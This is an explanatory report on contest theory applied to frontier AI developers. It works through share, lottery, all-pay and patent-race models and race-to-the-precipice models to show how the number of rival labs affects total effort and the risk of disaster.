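# How the Number of Rival AI Developers Affects Total Effort and Disaster Risk in Share Contests

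## Share contests, rival developers and the quantities being compared

In a share contest, rivals compete for a prize that is divided in proportion to each one's effort. Economists use share contests to describe firms that advertise against one another, groups that lobby for the same subsidy, and research teams at work on the same invention. The rivals in this report are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. They spend heavily on chips, data centres and staff, and they sell similar products to overlapping customers. Many researchers also fear that one of these systems could cause a disaster that harms everybody, including the developers. Adding a developer may therefore change both how hard the others compete and the odds of disaster.

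Suppose two firms divide a market worth 100 in proportion to their spending. If each spends 20, each gets half the market and keeps 30 after costs. If one raises its spending to 25, it accounts for 25 of the 45 spent in total, so its share rises to 55.6 percent and it keeps 30.6. Its rival, still spending 20, keeps 24.4. The firm that raised its spending paid 5 more to take 5.6 from its rival, a net gain of 0.6.

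The rival has the same reason to spend more. The escalation stops once both spend 25 and each keeps 25, because a firm that went on to 30 would keep 24.5 and a firm that went back to 20 would keep 24.4. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no contestant gains by changing its own choice alone. Two AI companies are in equilibrium when neither would profit from a larger or smaller training budget as long as the other's budget stays the same. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) note in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* that spending a quarter of the prize each is the textbook result for two contestants. An equilibrium need not be good for the contestants, since both firms would keep more if each spent 20, and more still if each spent 5. But at those levels, each could gain by spending more.

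### The formula that divides the prize

A contest, in the definition of Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, is a game in which each player exerts effort to improve its chance of winning a prize. Two labs that each train a new model to win over the same corporate customers are in one. The formula that turns everyone's effort into chances or shares is the contest success function, and its most common version is

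$$p_i = \frac{x_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j x_j^{\alpha}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the effort of contestant $i$, the sum runs over all contestants, and $\alpha$ is a positive number. When $\alpha = 1$, each contestant's share is proportional to its effort, as in the two-firm example. For AI companies, the efforts could be compute budgets and the shares could be shares of subscription revenue.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that $p_i$ can be read as either the fraction of the prize that a contestant receives or the probability that it receives the whole prize. The first reading makes the game a share contest, as when several chatbot makers earn revenue side by side and the bigger spenders earn more. The second makes it a lottery contest, as when labs compete for an exclusive government contract and spending more improves a lab's odds, but a lab that spends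 less can still win by luck.

On average the two come to the same thing. At 25 each, the firms in the share contest keep 25 for certain. In the lottery contest one firm ends with 75 and the other is out of pocket by 25, and a firm that cares only about its average result should spend exactly as much in either case. (Whether real people do is another matter.)

In an all-pay contest, the contestant who puts in the most effort wins the whole prize, and luck plays no part. The losers do not get their effort back, as when several labs each finance a huge training run and one customer buys only the top-scoring model. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) model the race to an AI with broadly human abilities as an all-pay contest and conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part.

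Cason and colleagues derived the equilibria of all three contest types in one model, with two players, a prize of 100, a cost that rises with the square of effort, and some random noise in how effort translates into performance. With little noise, the predicted effort is 34.6 in both the share contest and the lottery contest, and 70.7 when the best performer wins outright. Each player expects to gain 38 after costs at an effort of 34.6, but nothing at 70.7, because the two players' costs add up to the entire prize.

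Decisiveness is the exponent $\alpha$. The higher it is, the more a small lead in spending increases a firm's market share. Suppose again that one firm spends 25 and the other 20. The bigger spender gets 52.8 percent of the market with $\alpha = 0.5$, 61 percent with $\alpha = 2$, 75 percent with $\alpha = 5$, and nearly 99 percent with $\alpha = 20$. According to Jia and colleagues, the outcome becomes a random draw that does not depend on effort as the exponent falls to zero, and the game becomes an all-pay contest as the exponent grows without limit.

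Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use "decisiveness" in much the same sense. They expect it to be low when a team has to search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. By that standard, the next version of an established chatbot would make for a more decisive contest than a wholly new kind of AI.

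Some models of AI competition use a different success function, which depends on the gap between contestants rather than their ratio. A firm that spends nothing gets nothing under the ratio formula but keeps some share under the gap formula, much as an outdated AI model might keep a few loyal users. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the gap formula to the dates at which labs reach a very advanced system. With the sensitivity that Gan fits, a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals wins the commercial prize with probability 55 percent, compared with one third if all three were tied. The sensitivity parameter, like $\alpha$, controls how much a lead improves the chance of winning, but the values of the two parameters are not comparable.

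Economists disagree about which of these contests AI development resembles. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a powerful military technology could shift the balance between states so abruptly that a share contest would be the wrong model. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every developer ends up with some product to compete with, and allows either reading of the formula. Gan combines the two, with one prize for commercial leadership and a separate business value that every lab keeps if no catastrophe occurs. The current market for AI services, where several developers earn revenue at once, looks much more like a share contest than a contest with one winner, but a race to build a system that made all others obsolete would not.

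### Per-firm effort, total effort and disaster risk

A "more intense race" can refer to any of three quantities, which can move in different directions. Per-firm effort is the effort one contestant exerts in equilibrium. Total effort is the sum over all contestants. Disaster risk is the probability that at least one contestant's system causes a catastrophe.

Suppose two firms spend 25 each, a third joins them, and all three then settle at 22. Each original firm now spends less, but total spending has risen from 50 to 66. Whether the race has intensified or eased depends on whether one measures total spending or spending per firm, and neither measure is enough to determine how the risk of disaster has changed. If risk grows with all the research done anywhere, it follows the total. If it depends on how far the boldest developer goes, it follows spending per firm. If the extra money pays for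 safety testing, risk may follow neither.

"Effort" means different things in different models. In the standard contest, it costs money. In Polborn's model, a developer competes by loosening the restraints on its technology, which costs no money but raises the chance of disaster. In Gan's model, labs choose what share of their compute goes into capability research. Less effort in Polborn's sense is clearly safer, but it is much less clear that a company becomes safer by cutting its whole budget, including its safety team.

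Competition does not always push firms to hurry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait too long because each would rather learn from a rival's experiments than run its own.

Risk also needs a unit that adds up properly across developers, and probabilities do not. Hazard does. It is the rate at which disaster threatens, given that none has happened yet, and a total hazard $H$ over some period gives a disaster probability of

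$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of disaster of about 11 percent. Two developers that each carry that hazard have a total hazard of 0.24, which gives a probability of about 21 percent. The probability rises more slowly when the total hazard is already high. A total hazard of 1.39 gives a 75 percent chance of disaster, and doubling it raises the chance to about 94 percent.

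### Three ways to add a developer

"One more developer" is an incomplete description of an experiment, because something else has to stay fixed while the number changes.

In the usual textbook case, the prize stays the same size and the newcomer brings its own resources. For example, a rich company from another industry opens an AI lab with chips it would otherwise have used elsewhere. The market of 100 is then split equally among three firms instead of two, and total effort can rise.

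A different experiment divides a fixed industry stock of compute and talent among more developers. Two developers with 60,000 chips each become three with 40,000 each, perhaps because a regulator broke up a company or a group of engineers left to found their own. Total resources stay the same, but the firms may divide them differently between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study this case in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* and find that fragmentation shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, explains that each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter.

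Entry can also enlarge the prize. If the third firm attracts customers who had no use for the existing products, the market might grow from 100 to 150, and three equal firms would still collect 50 each. Hirshleifer remarked that a fuller economic model would typically derive the value of the prize, whereas contest models assume it. Gan's model partly does this. The prize for leadership stays fixed, but each lab adds its own business value, so in the baseline a fourth lab raises the total at stake by a sixth and reduces the contested part from one half to 43 percent. Each lab also brings its own compute, so Gan's experiment combines features of the textbook case and the growing prize.

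These distinctions matter for policy. A merger and a ban on new entrants both leave fewer developers, but a merger pools the resources of two developers, while a ban keeps resources out of the industry. A finding about one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### Whose system can cause the disaster

Modelers must also choose a disaster rule, an assumption about whose system can cause a disaster. Under the winner-only rule, the race ends when one developer finishes, the others stop, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues start from this rule and later relax it so that the loser's conduct affects the risk too. Under the least-safe rule, the most reckless developer determines the risk for everyone. That fits a technology with one unknown danger threshold, since if the least cautious design turns out to be harmless, the more cautious ones are harmless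 too. Under the separate-hazard rule, each system can fail in its own way and the hazards add up, as in Gan's model, where a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab had at stake.

The choice of rule can matter even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose there are three developers. Two have systems that each carry a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the third has a system that carries a 20 percent chance. All are equally likely to win, and failures are independent wherever more than one system can fail. Then a fourth developer enters with a system that carries a 10 percent chance of disaster.

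| Disaster rule | Risk with three developers | Risk with four |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| Least safe | 20% | 20% |
| Each separately | 35.2% | 41.7% |

A careful newcomer lowers the risk under the winner-only rule, because it might win in place of a less careful developer. It doesn't change the risk under the least-safe rule, and it raises the risk under the separate-hazard rule unless it is perfectly safe. A reckless newcomer, with a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, raises the risk under every rule. These results assume that the incumbents don't change their behavior when the newcomer enters. Their response is harder to work out, and theorists contradict one another about it.

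### More teams, or exactly two

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, teams skimp on safety to finish first, and extra teams usually make disaster more likely. In Polborn's model, developers also trade safety for an advantage over their rivals, but the outcome is least safe with two competitors, and each additional one makes it safer or leaves it unchanged, provided that no developer values winning more than it fears catastrophe.

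The two models differ in several ways, any of which could explain the reversal. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model gives everything to the team with the highest score and uses the winner-only rule, while Polborn's uses the proportional formula with an adjustable exponent and the least-safe rule. In the 2013 model, sufficiently hostile teams also consider a rival's success no better than a disaster, whereas Polborn's developers always prefer losing to a disaster. Polborn is also one of the three economists who found in 2026 that fragmentation raises the risk, in a model where the firms divide a fixed pool of resources.

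## Theory of effort: what entry does to each firm's spending and to the total

The textbook contest is simpler than the 2013 race model or Polborn's because firms spend only money and face no risk of disaster. Its main result is that when a rival enters a share contest, each firm spends less but the industry spends more in total. This holds for equal firms with constant costs and a prize of fixed size, and relaxing some of those conditions can overturn part of the result.

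### The symmetric share contest, step by step

Suppose $n$ identical firms divide a prize worth $V$, such as a year's revenue in some market. Firm $i$ spends $x_i$, and its profit is its share of the prize minus what it spent:

$$\pi_i = V\,\frac{x_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j x_j^{\alpha}} - x_i$$

Spending more pays as long as an extra dollar brings in more than a dollar of revenue. The firm has no reason to change once its last dollar brings in exactly one dollar, given what its rivals spend. In symbols, the derivative of the revenue term equals 1:

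$$V\,\frac{\alpha\, x_i^{\alpha-1}\sum_{j\neq i}x_j^{\alpha}}{\left(\sum_j x_j^{\alpha}\right)^2} = 1$$

In a symmetric equilibrium every firm spends the same amount $x$. The sum over the rivals becomes $(n-1)x^{\alpha}$, the sum over all firms becomes $nx^{\alpha}$, and the left side shrinks to $\alpha V(n-1)/(n^2x)$. Solving for $x$ gives per-firm effort, and multiplying by $n$ gives total effort:

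$$x^* = \frac{\alpha V(n-1)}{n^2}, \qquad X^* = \frac{\alpha V(n-1)}{n}$$

For $\alpha = 1$ these are the standard results, and *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) derives them the same way. Each firm collects $V/n$ and spends $V(n-1)/n^2$, which leaves a profit of $V/n^2$. With a prize of 100, the numbers are as follows.

| Firms | Per-firm effort | Total effort | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
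| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Total effort rises with entry because a firm with a smaller share bears less of the dilution its spending causes. Each extra dollar a firm spends gives it a claim on the prize but makes every dollar already in the contest, including its own, worth a little less. A firm with half the market bears half of that dilution, while a firm with a tenth bears only a tenth and its rivals bear the rest. With $\alpha = 1$, each firm's equilibrium condition simplifies to $X = V(1-s)$, where $X$ is total effort, $V$ is the value of the prize, and $s$ is the firm's own share. As entry shrinks every share, total effort rises toward $V$. It can't exceed $V$, so it grows more and more slowly as firms enter, and each firm spends less.

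A firm whose rivals together spend $Y$ does best to spend $\sqrt{VY}-Y$. When a third firm enters against two incumbents spending 25 each, its best reply to their combined 50 is 20.7. Each incumbent's rivals now together spend 45.7, so its best reply falls from 25 to 21.9. After further adjustment, all three firms settle at 22.2.

That best reply rises with $Y$ until the rivals' combined spending reaches a quarter of the prize, then falls. A lone firm would spend almost nothing, since any amount wins it the whole market. With one rival, it spends 25, which is the peak of its best reply. Each later entrant raises the rivals' combined spending further past a quarter of the prize, so each firm spends less. Per-firm effort is therefore highest with two firms, the same number at which Polborn's developers run the greatest risk.

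Decisiveness multiplies per-firm effort and total effort by the same factor. With $\alpha = 0.5$ every figure for effort in the table halves. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 is more delicate, because the firms may run out of profit. With a general exponent, profit per firm is

$$\pi^* = \frac{V\left[n-\alpha(n-1)\right]}{n^2}$$

and firms avoid a loss only if $\alpha \le n/(n-1)$. The ceiling on $\alpha$ is 2 for two firms, 1.5 for three, 1.25 for five and 1.11 for ten.

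At $\alpha = 1.5$, three firms spend 33.3 each and make no profit. If a fourth joined and all of them followed the formula, each would spend 28.1 to collect 25. This isn't an equilibrium, because any of them would do better to spend nothing. In one equilibrium, the original three still spend 33.3 each and the fourth stays out, because any amount it spent would exceed what it earned. A market that greatly rewards a small lead may therefore support very few developers, even if nothing bars others from entering.

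### Lotteries, risk aversion and all-pay contests

The table above also applies to lottery contests. A firm's expected profit in a lottery contest is its chance of winning times $V$, minus its spending. This is the same expression as in the share contest, so the equilibrium is the same.

The equivalence between share and lottery contests can fail if firms care about more than expected profit. Cason and colleagues derive it for risk-neutral players, who are indifferent between 50 for certain and a coin toss for 100. Risk aversion makes no difference in a share contest without noise, since each firm knows exactly what it will keep. In a lottery contest, more effort improves a firm's odds but also leaves it worse off if it loses.

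As an illustration, take firms that value an amount of money $w$ at $-e^{-w/100}$, a common way to represent risk aversion. Such a firm would accept about 38 for certain in place of a coin toss for 100. In a lottery contest for 100, two of these firms spend 23.1 each, and ten spend 6.1 each, compared with 25 and 9 for risk-neutral firms. Going from two firms to ten raises total effort from 46 to 61, where risk-neutral firms would have gone from 50 to 90. The gap widens with entry because a firm with nine rivals will most likely lose, and it is paying for a small chance. Other forms of risk aversion can have different effects. (Laboratory subjects actually spend more in the lottery contest than in the share contest, so something besides risk aversion must be at work.)

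All-pay contests need a different kind of solution, in which firms randomize their spending, because no fixed level of effort can be an equilibrium. If a firm were sure to spend 40, a rival could take the whole prize by spending 41, and the first firm would then prefer to spend 42 or nothing. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) work out all the equilibria with randomized spending in *The all-pay auction with complete information*.

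With two equal firms and a prize of 100, each firm picks its effort at random, with every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. A firm that spends 30 wins with probability 30 percent, so its expected winnings equal its spending. Its expected profit is also zero at any other amount in that range, so it has no reason to prefer one amount to another. Each firm spends 50 on average, which makes expected total effort 100, the entire prize, compared with 50 in the share contest with two firms.

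A third firm doesn't change that total. In the symmetric equilibrium with $n$ firms, the probability that a given firm spends less than $x$ is $(x/V)^{1/(n-1)}$, which makes average effort $V/n$ per firm and $V$ overall. With three or more firms there is also a continuum of asymmetric equilibria. In one, the third firm stays out and the others behave as if it did not exist. In another, it stays out half the time and spends more than 25 whenever it takes part, and the three firms spend 35.4, 35.4 and 29.2 on average. Baye and colleagues prove that expected total effort is $V$ and expected profit is zero in all of these equilibria. Theory therefore determines the average total, but not how much each incumbent cuts back, or whether it cuts back at all. The total in any single contest can also be far from the average. With two firms, it can be anything from 0 to 200.

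In the symmetric equilibrium, entry reduces the winner's expected effort, which is $nV/(2n-1)$, or 66.7 with two firms, 60 with three and close to 50 with very many. If danger depended on the highest effort by any one firm rather than on total effort, an extra firm would slightly lower the danger.

These results change when firms value the prize differently. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a leading firm and 60 to a challenger. The leader never needs to spend more than 60, and expected total effort is only 48. Adding a firm that values the prize at 50 has no effect, because it never takes part. Adding a second challenger that also values the prize at 60 can even lower the total. If both challengers are equally active, each has to compete with the other as well as with the leader, and expected total effort falls to about 46. Baye and colleagues show that the total is highest when only one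 of the challengers competes.

### Entry costs, rising costs, unequal firms and a changing prize

The number of firms has been a given so far, but firms decide for themselves whether to enter. Suppose each must pay a fixed cost $F$ to take part, whatever it spends afterwards. For an AI company, this might be the smallest computing cluster on which it could train a competitive model. With $\alpha = 1$, a firm that is one of $n$ earns $V/n^2$ before the fixed cost, so firms keep entering until $V/n^2$ has fallen to about $F$. That gives

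$$n \approx \sqrt{V/F}$$

With a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4, five firms enter. Together they spend 80 on competing and 20 on entry costs, which uses up the whole prize. If the entry cost is 5, only four firms enter. Each makes a profit of 1.25, but if a fifth entered, each would lose 1.

The number of firms varies with the square root of the prize divided by the entry cost, so it doubles only if the prize quadruples or the entry cost falls to a quarter. A subsidy that cut the entry cost from 4 to 1 would increase the number of firms from five to ten and total competitive effort from 80 to 90. A licence fee that raised the entry cost from 4 to 25 would leave two firms and reduce total effort to 50, although each firm would spend 25 instead of 16.

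Free entry can bring in more firms than would be best for society. *Search Contests* (2026) models rivals who search for a solution by drawing at random, without seeing what the others have drawn. A planner would choose exactly two searchers, but free entry leads to more.

Costs per unit of effort may also rise. A lab that wants to double its research output may have to more than double its budget once it has hired the people best suited to the work. Reichel (2025), in *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision*, solves a contest of this kind as a model of triathlon races. Each athlete's cost rises with the square of effort. If effort $x$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, each of $n$ equal contestants exerts

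$$x^* = \sqrt{V}\,\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{n}$$

and total effort is $\sqrt{V(n-1)}$. With a prize of 100, total effort is 10 units with two contestants, 20 with five and 30 with ten, and it goes on growing without limit. Total spending is much less responsive. It is 25 with two contestants and 45 with ten, and it never reaches 50, because as Reichel shows it equals half the prize times $(n-1)/n$.

Total effort can triple while total spending less than doubles, because each contestant gives up its last and most expensive units of effort when rivals enter. Ten contestants that exert 3 units each spend less per unit than two that exert 5 each. Total spending on AI research could therefore be a poor guide to how much research gets done when the number of developers changes. If the danger grows with the amount of research, spending figures would understate the effect of entry on it.

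Real firms also differ in how efficiently they turn money into results. Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, set out the equilibrium for contestants who value the prize differently. A company that pays twice as much for each unit of effort behaves like one that values the prize half as much, so the same result covers differences in efficiency. If $m$ firms are active and firm $i$ values the prize at $v_i$, total effort and the effort of each active firm are

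$$X = \frac{m-1}{\sum_{i\le m} 1/v_i}, \qquad x_i = X\left(1-\frac{X}{v_i}\right)$$

A firm stays out if it values the prize at less than the total effort of the others, $X$. Its first unit of effort would win it a share $1/X$ of the prize, worth $v_i/X$, which is less than the unit's cost of 1. Against two incumbents that value the prize at 100 and together exert 50, a newcomer will compete only if its unit costs are less than double theirs. Against five incumbents the limit is 1.25 times their costs, and against ten it is 1.11 times. A crowded contest thus keeps out firms that are only slightly less efficient than the incumbents, even if entry is free.

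Inequality also creates an exception to the rule that incumbents cut back when a firm enters. Suppose a leader values the prize at 100 and a weaker rival values it at 60. The leader exerts 23.4 and the rival 14.1. If a firm as strong as the leader then enters, the leader and the newcomer each exert 24.8 and the weaker firm cuts its effort to 5. The leader's effort rises because its only rival had exerted less than a quarter of the leader's prize value, and in that range the leader's best reply is to exert more when its rivals do. If another equally strong firm enters, total effort reaches 66.7 and the weak firm drops out, so the number of active firms remains three.

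Finally, entry may change the size of the prize. If every entrant brings customers worth 50, the prize is 100 with two firms, 150 with three and 500 with ten. Per-firm effort then rises from 25 to 33.3 to 45, and total effort rises from 50 to 100 to 450. Incumbents can respond to entry by spending more even if the prize grows much more slowly than this. With equal firms, a 12.5 percent increase in the prize cancels the effect of a third firm on per-firm effort, and a further 18.5 percent increase cancels the effect of a fourth.

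Entry can also shrink the prize, because stronger price competition lowers the profit available to win. In the standard Cournot model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as output rises. *Innovation and product market concentration* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2022) uses a version in which three firms together earn 84 percent of what two would earn, four earn 72 percent and ten earn 37 percent. If the prize in a share contest shrank at that rate from a starting value of 100, total effort would be 50 with two firms, 56.3 with three, 54 with four and 33.5 with ten. So whether entry raises total effort depends on how it affects profits. A third firm would lower the total only if it shrank the prize by more than a quarter.

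The results above assume that firms choose their budgets without seeing what the others have chosen. Hinnosaar studies what happens when firms choose in turn and each sees the total so far. With two equal firms, the outcome is the same as when they choose simultaneously. With three equal firms and a prize of 100, the method gives efforts of 35.9, 26.3 and 16.7, for a total of 78.9, compared with 66.7 when they choose simultaneously. The total is higher because early firms spend more to discourage later ones, and the later firms cut back by less than the early firms added.

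This effect grows quickly with the number of firms. Hinnosaar calculates that five firms moving in sequence exert more total effort than 24 moving simultaneously, and that 14 in sequence exert more than 16,000 moving simultaneously. Firms that announce their investments publicly may compete much harder than one would expect from their number.

### Patent races

A patent race is a contest over time. Several firms look for the same invention, the first to find it takes the whole reward, and money buys speed. Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, assumes that each firm makes a single investment $x$ at the start. The investment gives it a discovery rate $h(x)$, the chance per unit of time that it makes the invention if it has not done so yet. If the rivals' discovery rates add up to $a$, the reward is worth $V$ on the day of the invention and firms discount future money at a rate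 $r$, the firm's expected profit is

$$\frac{V\,h(x)}{a+r+h(x)} - x$$

The fraction is close to the chance of winning a lottery contest, with discovery rates in place of efforts. Loury finds that, much as in the lottery contest, each firm invests less as more firms join. The invention still comes sooner, because the additional firms more than make up for the smaller investment by each one.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, an answer to Loury under the same main title, changed how firms pay. In their version, a firm spends $x$ per unit of time until somebody makes the invention, as it would on salaries or rented computers. (They also allow for a fixed cost at the start, which doesn't affect the choice of $x$.) Expected profit becomes

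$$\frac{V\,h(x)-x}{a+r+h(x)}$$

In Lee and Wilde's race, each firm invests more as more firms join, the opposite of Loury's result. Delbono and Lambertini quote the economist Jennifer Reinganum's 1984 explanation. In Loury's race, an extra rival lowers a firm's expected reward but leaves its cost unchanged, so the firm spends less. In Lee and Wilde's race, an extra rival also lowers the firm's expected cost, because the race is likely to end sooner and firms stop spending when it ends. This saving is large enough to make faster spending worthwhile.

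To compare the two versions, suppose the reward is 100, firms are so patient that discounting hardly matters, and each firm's yearly discovery rate is $0.1\sqrt{x}$. In the first version, $x$ is a payment at the start, and in the second it is yearly spending.

| Firms | Up-front payment per firm | Expected years to invention | Yearly spending per firm | Expected years to invention | Expected outlay per firm over the race |
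|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 1.41 | 11.1 | 1.50 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 1.00 | 16.0 | 0.83 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 0.71 | 19.8 | 0.45 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.47 | 22.4 | 0.21 | 4.7 |

The two middle columns show waits from different races. In the first, firms pay up front, and the wait with two firms is 1.41 years. In the second, firms pay yearly, and the wait with two firms is 1.50 years. When firms pay yearly, going from two firms to ten doubles each firm's yearly spending. But the race lasts only about a seventh as long, so each firm's total spending falls from 16.7 to 4.7. In this example, the two models give different results for how fast a firm spends, but in both it spends less in total. Which measure matters depends on what the answer is for. A firm that spends faster may have less time to test what it builds, even if it spends less in total.

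Lee and Wilde list four of the main conclusions in Loury's paper and find that two depend on how firms are assumed to pay for research: that each firm invests less as more firms enter, and that free entry leaves firms with unused research capacity when research has increasing returns at small scales. The other two hold under either cost assumption. For a given number of firms, each invests more than is best for society because it ignores that its own progress lowers its rivals' chances. Free entry also brings in too many firms when research has those increasing returns.

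Loury's race is in fact very close to the lottery contest. If the discovery rate is proportional to investment, so that $h(x)=kx$, firm $i$'s expected profit can take the form

$$V\,\frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j + r/k} - x_i$$

As the discount rate $r$ approaches zero, the extra term in the denominator vanishes, leaving the lottery contest with $\alpha = 1$. Hinnosaar sets out this derivation and credits the equivalence to a 2003 article by Baye and Hoppe. Baye and Hoppe also identified conditions under which research tournaments, where the best innovation wins, reduce to the same game. Under those conditions, results about one kind of competition apply to the others. For risk-neutral firms, the equivalence extends to the share contest, so a model of firms that split a market can give the same investment as a model of a race with one winner.

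When firms are impatient, the term $r/k$ acts like the fixed effort of an extra rival. A lone firm in a lottery contest has no reason to spend, but in Loury's race it still gains from getting its reward earlier. With $V = 100$ and $r/k = 4$, a lone firm in Loury's race would invest 16. The equivalence with the lottery contest doesn't extend to Lee and Wilde's race, where a firm's total cost depends on how fast its rivals work.

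Both papers also take the reward as fixed. Delbono and Lambertini let it depend on the number of firms by combining Lee and Wilde's race with a Cournot market. The firms race for a cheaper production method, and afterwards they all keep selling the same product. Their research effort depends on how much more the winner earns than it did before the invention, and on how much more it earns than a loser. Entry changes both gaps because it lowers profits before and after the invention.

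In numerical simulations with 1 to 100 firms, total research spending fell with each entrant when research was unproductive or firms were impatient. When research was productive, the total rose at first and then fell if the improvement was small, and rose throughout if the improvement was large. So Lee and Wilde's result, that rivalry makes each firm spend faster, depends on a reward that doesn't shrink as firms enter.

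AI developers don't fit either cost assumption exactly, because they pay for chips and buildings largely up front but keep paying for staff and electricity as long as development continues. In *Racing to Ruin*, a study of firms whose research could cause a disaster, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out that these models also reduce competition to a single investment choice. Real companies revise their plans whenever a rival releases something new.

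A more basic difference from the present market is that Lee and Wilde's race ends when one firm wins. A new rival brings forward the day when the others can stop paying, and that saving leads them to spend faster. If several developers go on earning revenue side by side, entry brings no such saving, and the share contest, in which equal firms each spend less as rivals enter, is the better guide. A race to a system that made all others obsolete would restore the saving, at least for the part of the budget that a losing company could stop paying.

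## Race models in which more teams raise the risk of disaster

In a race for a system that would make all others obsolete, a developer can also improve its chances without spending money, by skipping safety work. *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong and colleagues released in 2013 and published as an article in 2016, models teams that choose only how careful to be, not how much to spend.

Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and $\mu$. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, and its score is $c - s$. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. Under the winner-only rule, that AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

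$\mu$ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that takes no precautions adds 1 to its score. If $\mu$ is 10, that gain is small next to the usual differences in capability. If $\mu$ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes full precautions, however capable.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$. Armstrong and colleagues call $e$ enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The prize for winning is therefore worth $e$, and a team that loses still has $1-e$ if there is no disaster. The loss ratio $\ell=(1-e)/e$ is what a team loses in a disaster beyond its expected winnings, divided by the prize. It is 0 at $e=1$, 1 at $e=0.5$ and 9 at $e=0.1$.

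### Teams that know nobody's capability

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this assumption is less odd than it sounds, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build.

Suppose all teams choose the same $s$, and one considers cutting its safety by a small $\varepsilon$. The cut changes who wins only if the team would otherwise have finished less than $\varepsilon$ behind its best rival in capability. The chance of this is $\varepsilon/\mu$, whatever the rival's capability. Winning in place of a rival is worth $es$, because the prize is $e$ and the AI works with probability $s$. The expected gain is therefore $\varepsilon es/\mu$.

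The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous by $\varepsilon$. But that matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in $n$, so the expected cost is $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{risk} = 1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

These formulas hold when $\mu$ is less than $en$. Otherwise every team chooses full safety and there is no risk.

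With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If three more teams join and everyone stays at 0.5, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.005 in expected winnings, the same as with two teams. But its expected loss from the added risk of disaster falls from 0.005 to 0.002, because it now wins only one time in five. Teams therefore keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2 and the risk is 80 percent. With ten teams, the risk is 90 percent.

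With more rivals, a team therefore gains as much as before from cutting corners and expects less harm from doing so. A disaster would be just as bad, but the team is less likely to be the one that causes it. The team is also at risk from the other teams' recklessness, and it cannot reduce that risk by changing its own safety level.

Since $1/e$ equals $1+\ell$, the teams are completely safe as long as there are no more than $\mu(1+\ell)$ of them. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams strictly increase the danger in this version, but by their formula the increase begins only beyond that number. With $\mu = 4$ and $e = 0.5$, eight teams can race without any risk, and adding a ninth raises the risk to 11 percent. With a higher loss ratio, more teams can race safely, but an extra team still never reduces the risk. The loss ratio alone therefore can't explain Polborn's finding that additional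 players make the others less reckless in a share contest.

### Teams that know their own capability, or everyone's

In the private-information version, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A capable team is likely to win anyway, so it has more to lose from making its AI dangerous. In equilibrium, a team with capability $c$ chooses

$$s(c) = \frac{c}{e(n-1)+1}$$

up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, but it may have sacrificed safety to make sure of it.

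In the public-information version, every team knows all the capabilities, and only the gap $\Delta$ between the top two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing safety below $s-\Delta$. The runner-up gets at most $s-\Delta$ from winning this way and $(1-e)s$ from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its safety to $s = \Delta/e$ before the runner-up would prefer to overtake. With $e = 0.5$ and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4. The runner-up would have to drop to 0.2 to win, and it would get 0.2 whether it did so or let the leader win.

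At $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, the risk is the same in both versions, 66.7 percent with two teams and 83.3 percent with five. The versions differ when capability matters more and the teams are less hostile. With $\mu = 4$ and $e = 0.5$, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17.2% |
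| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| 7 | 0% | 12.5% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 33.9% | 44.0% |

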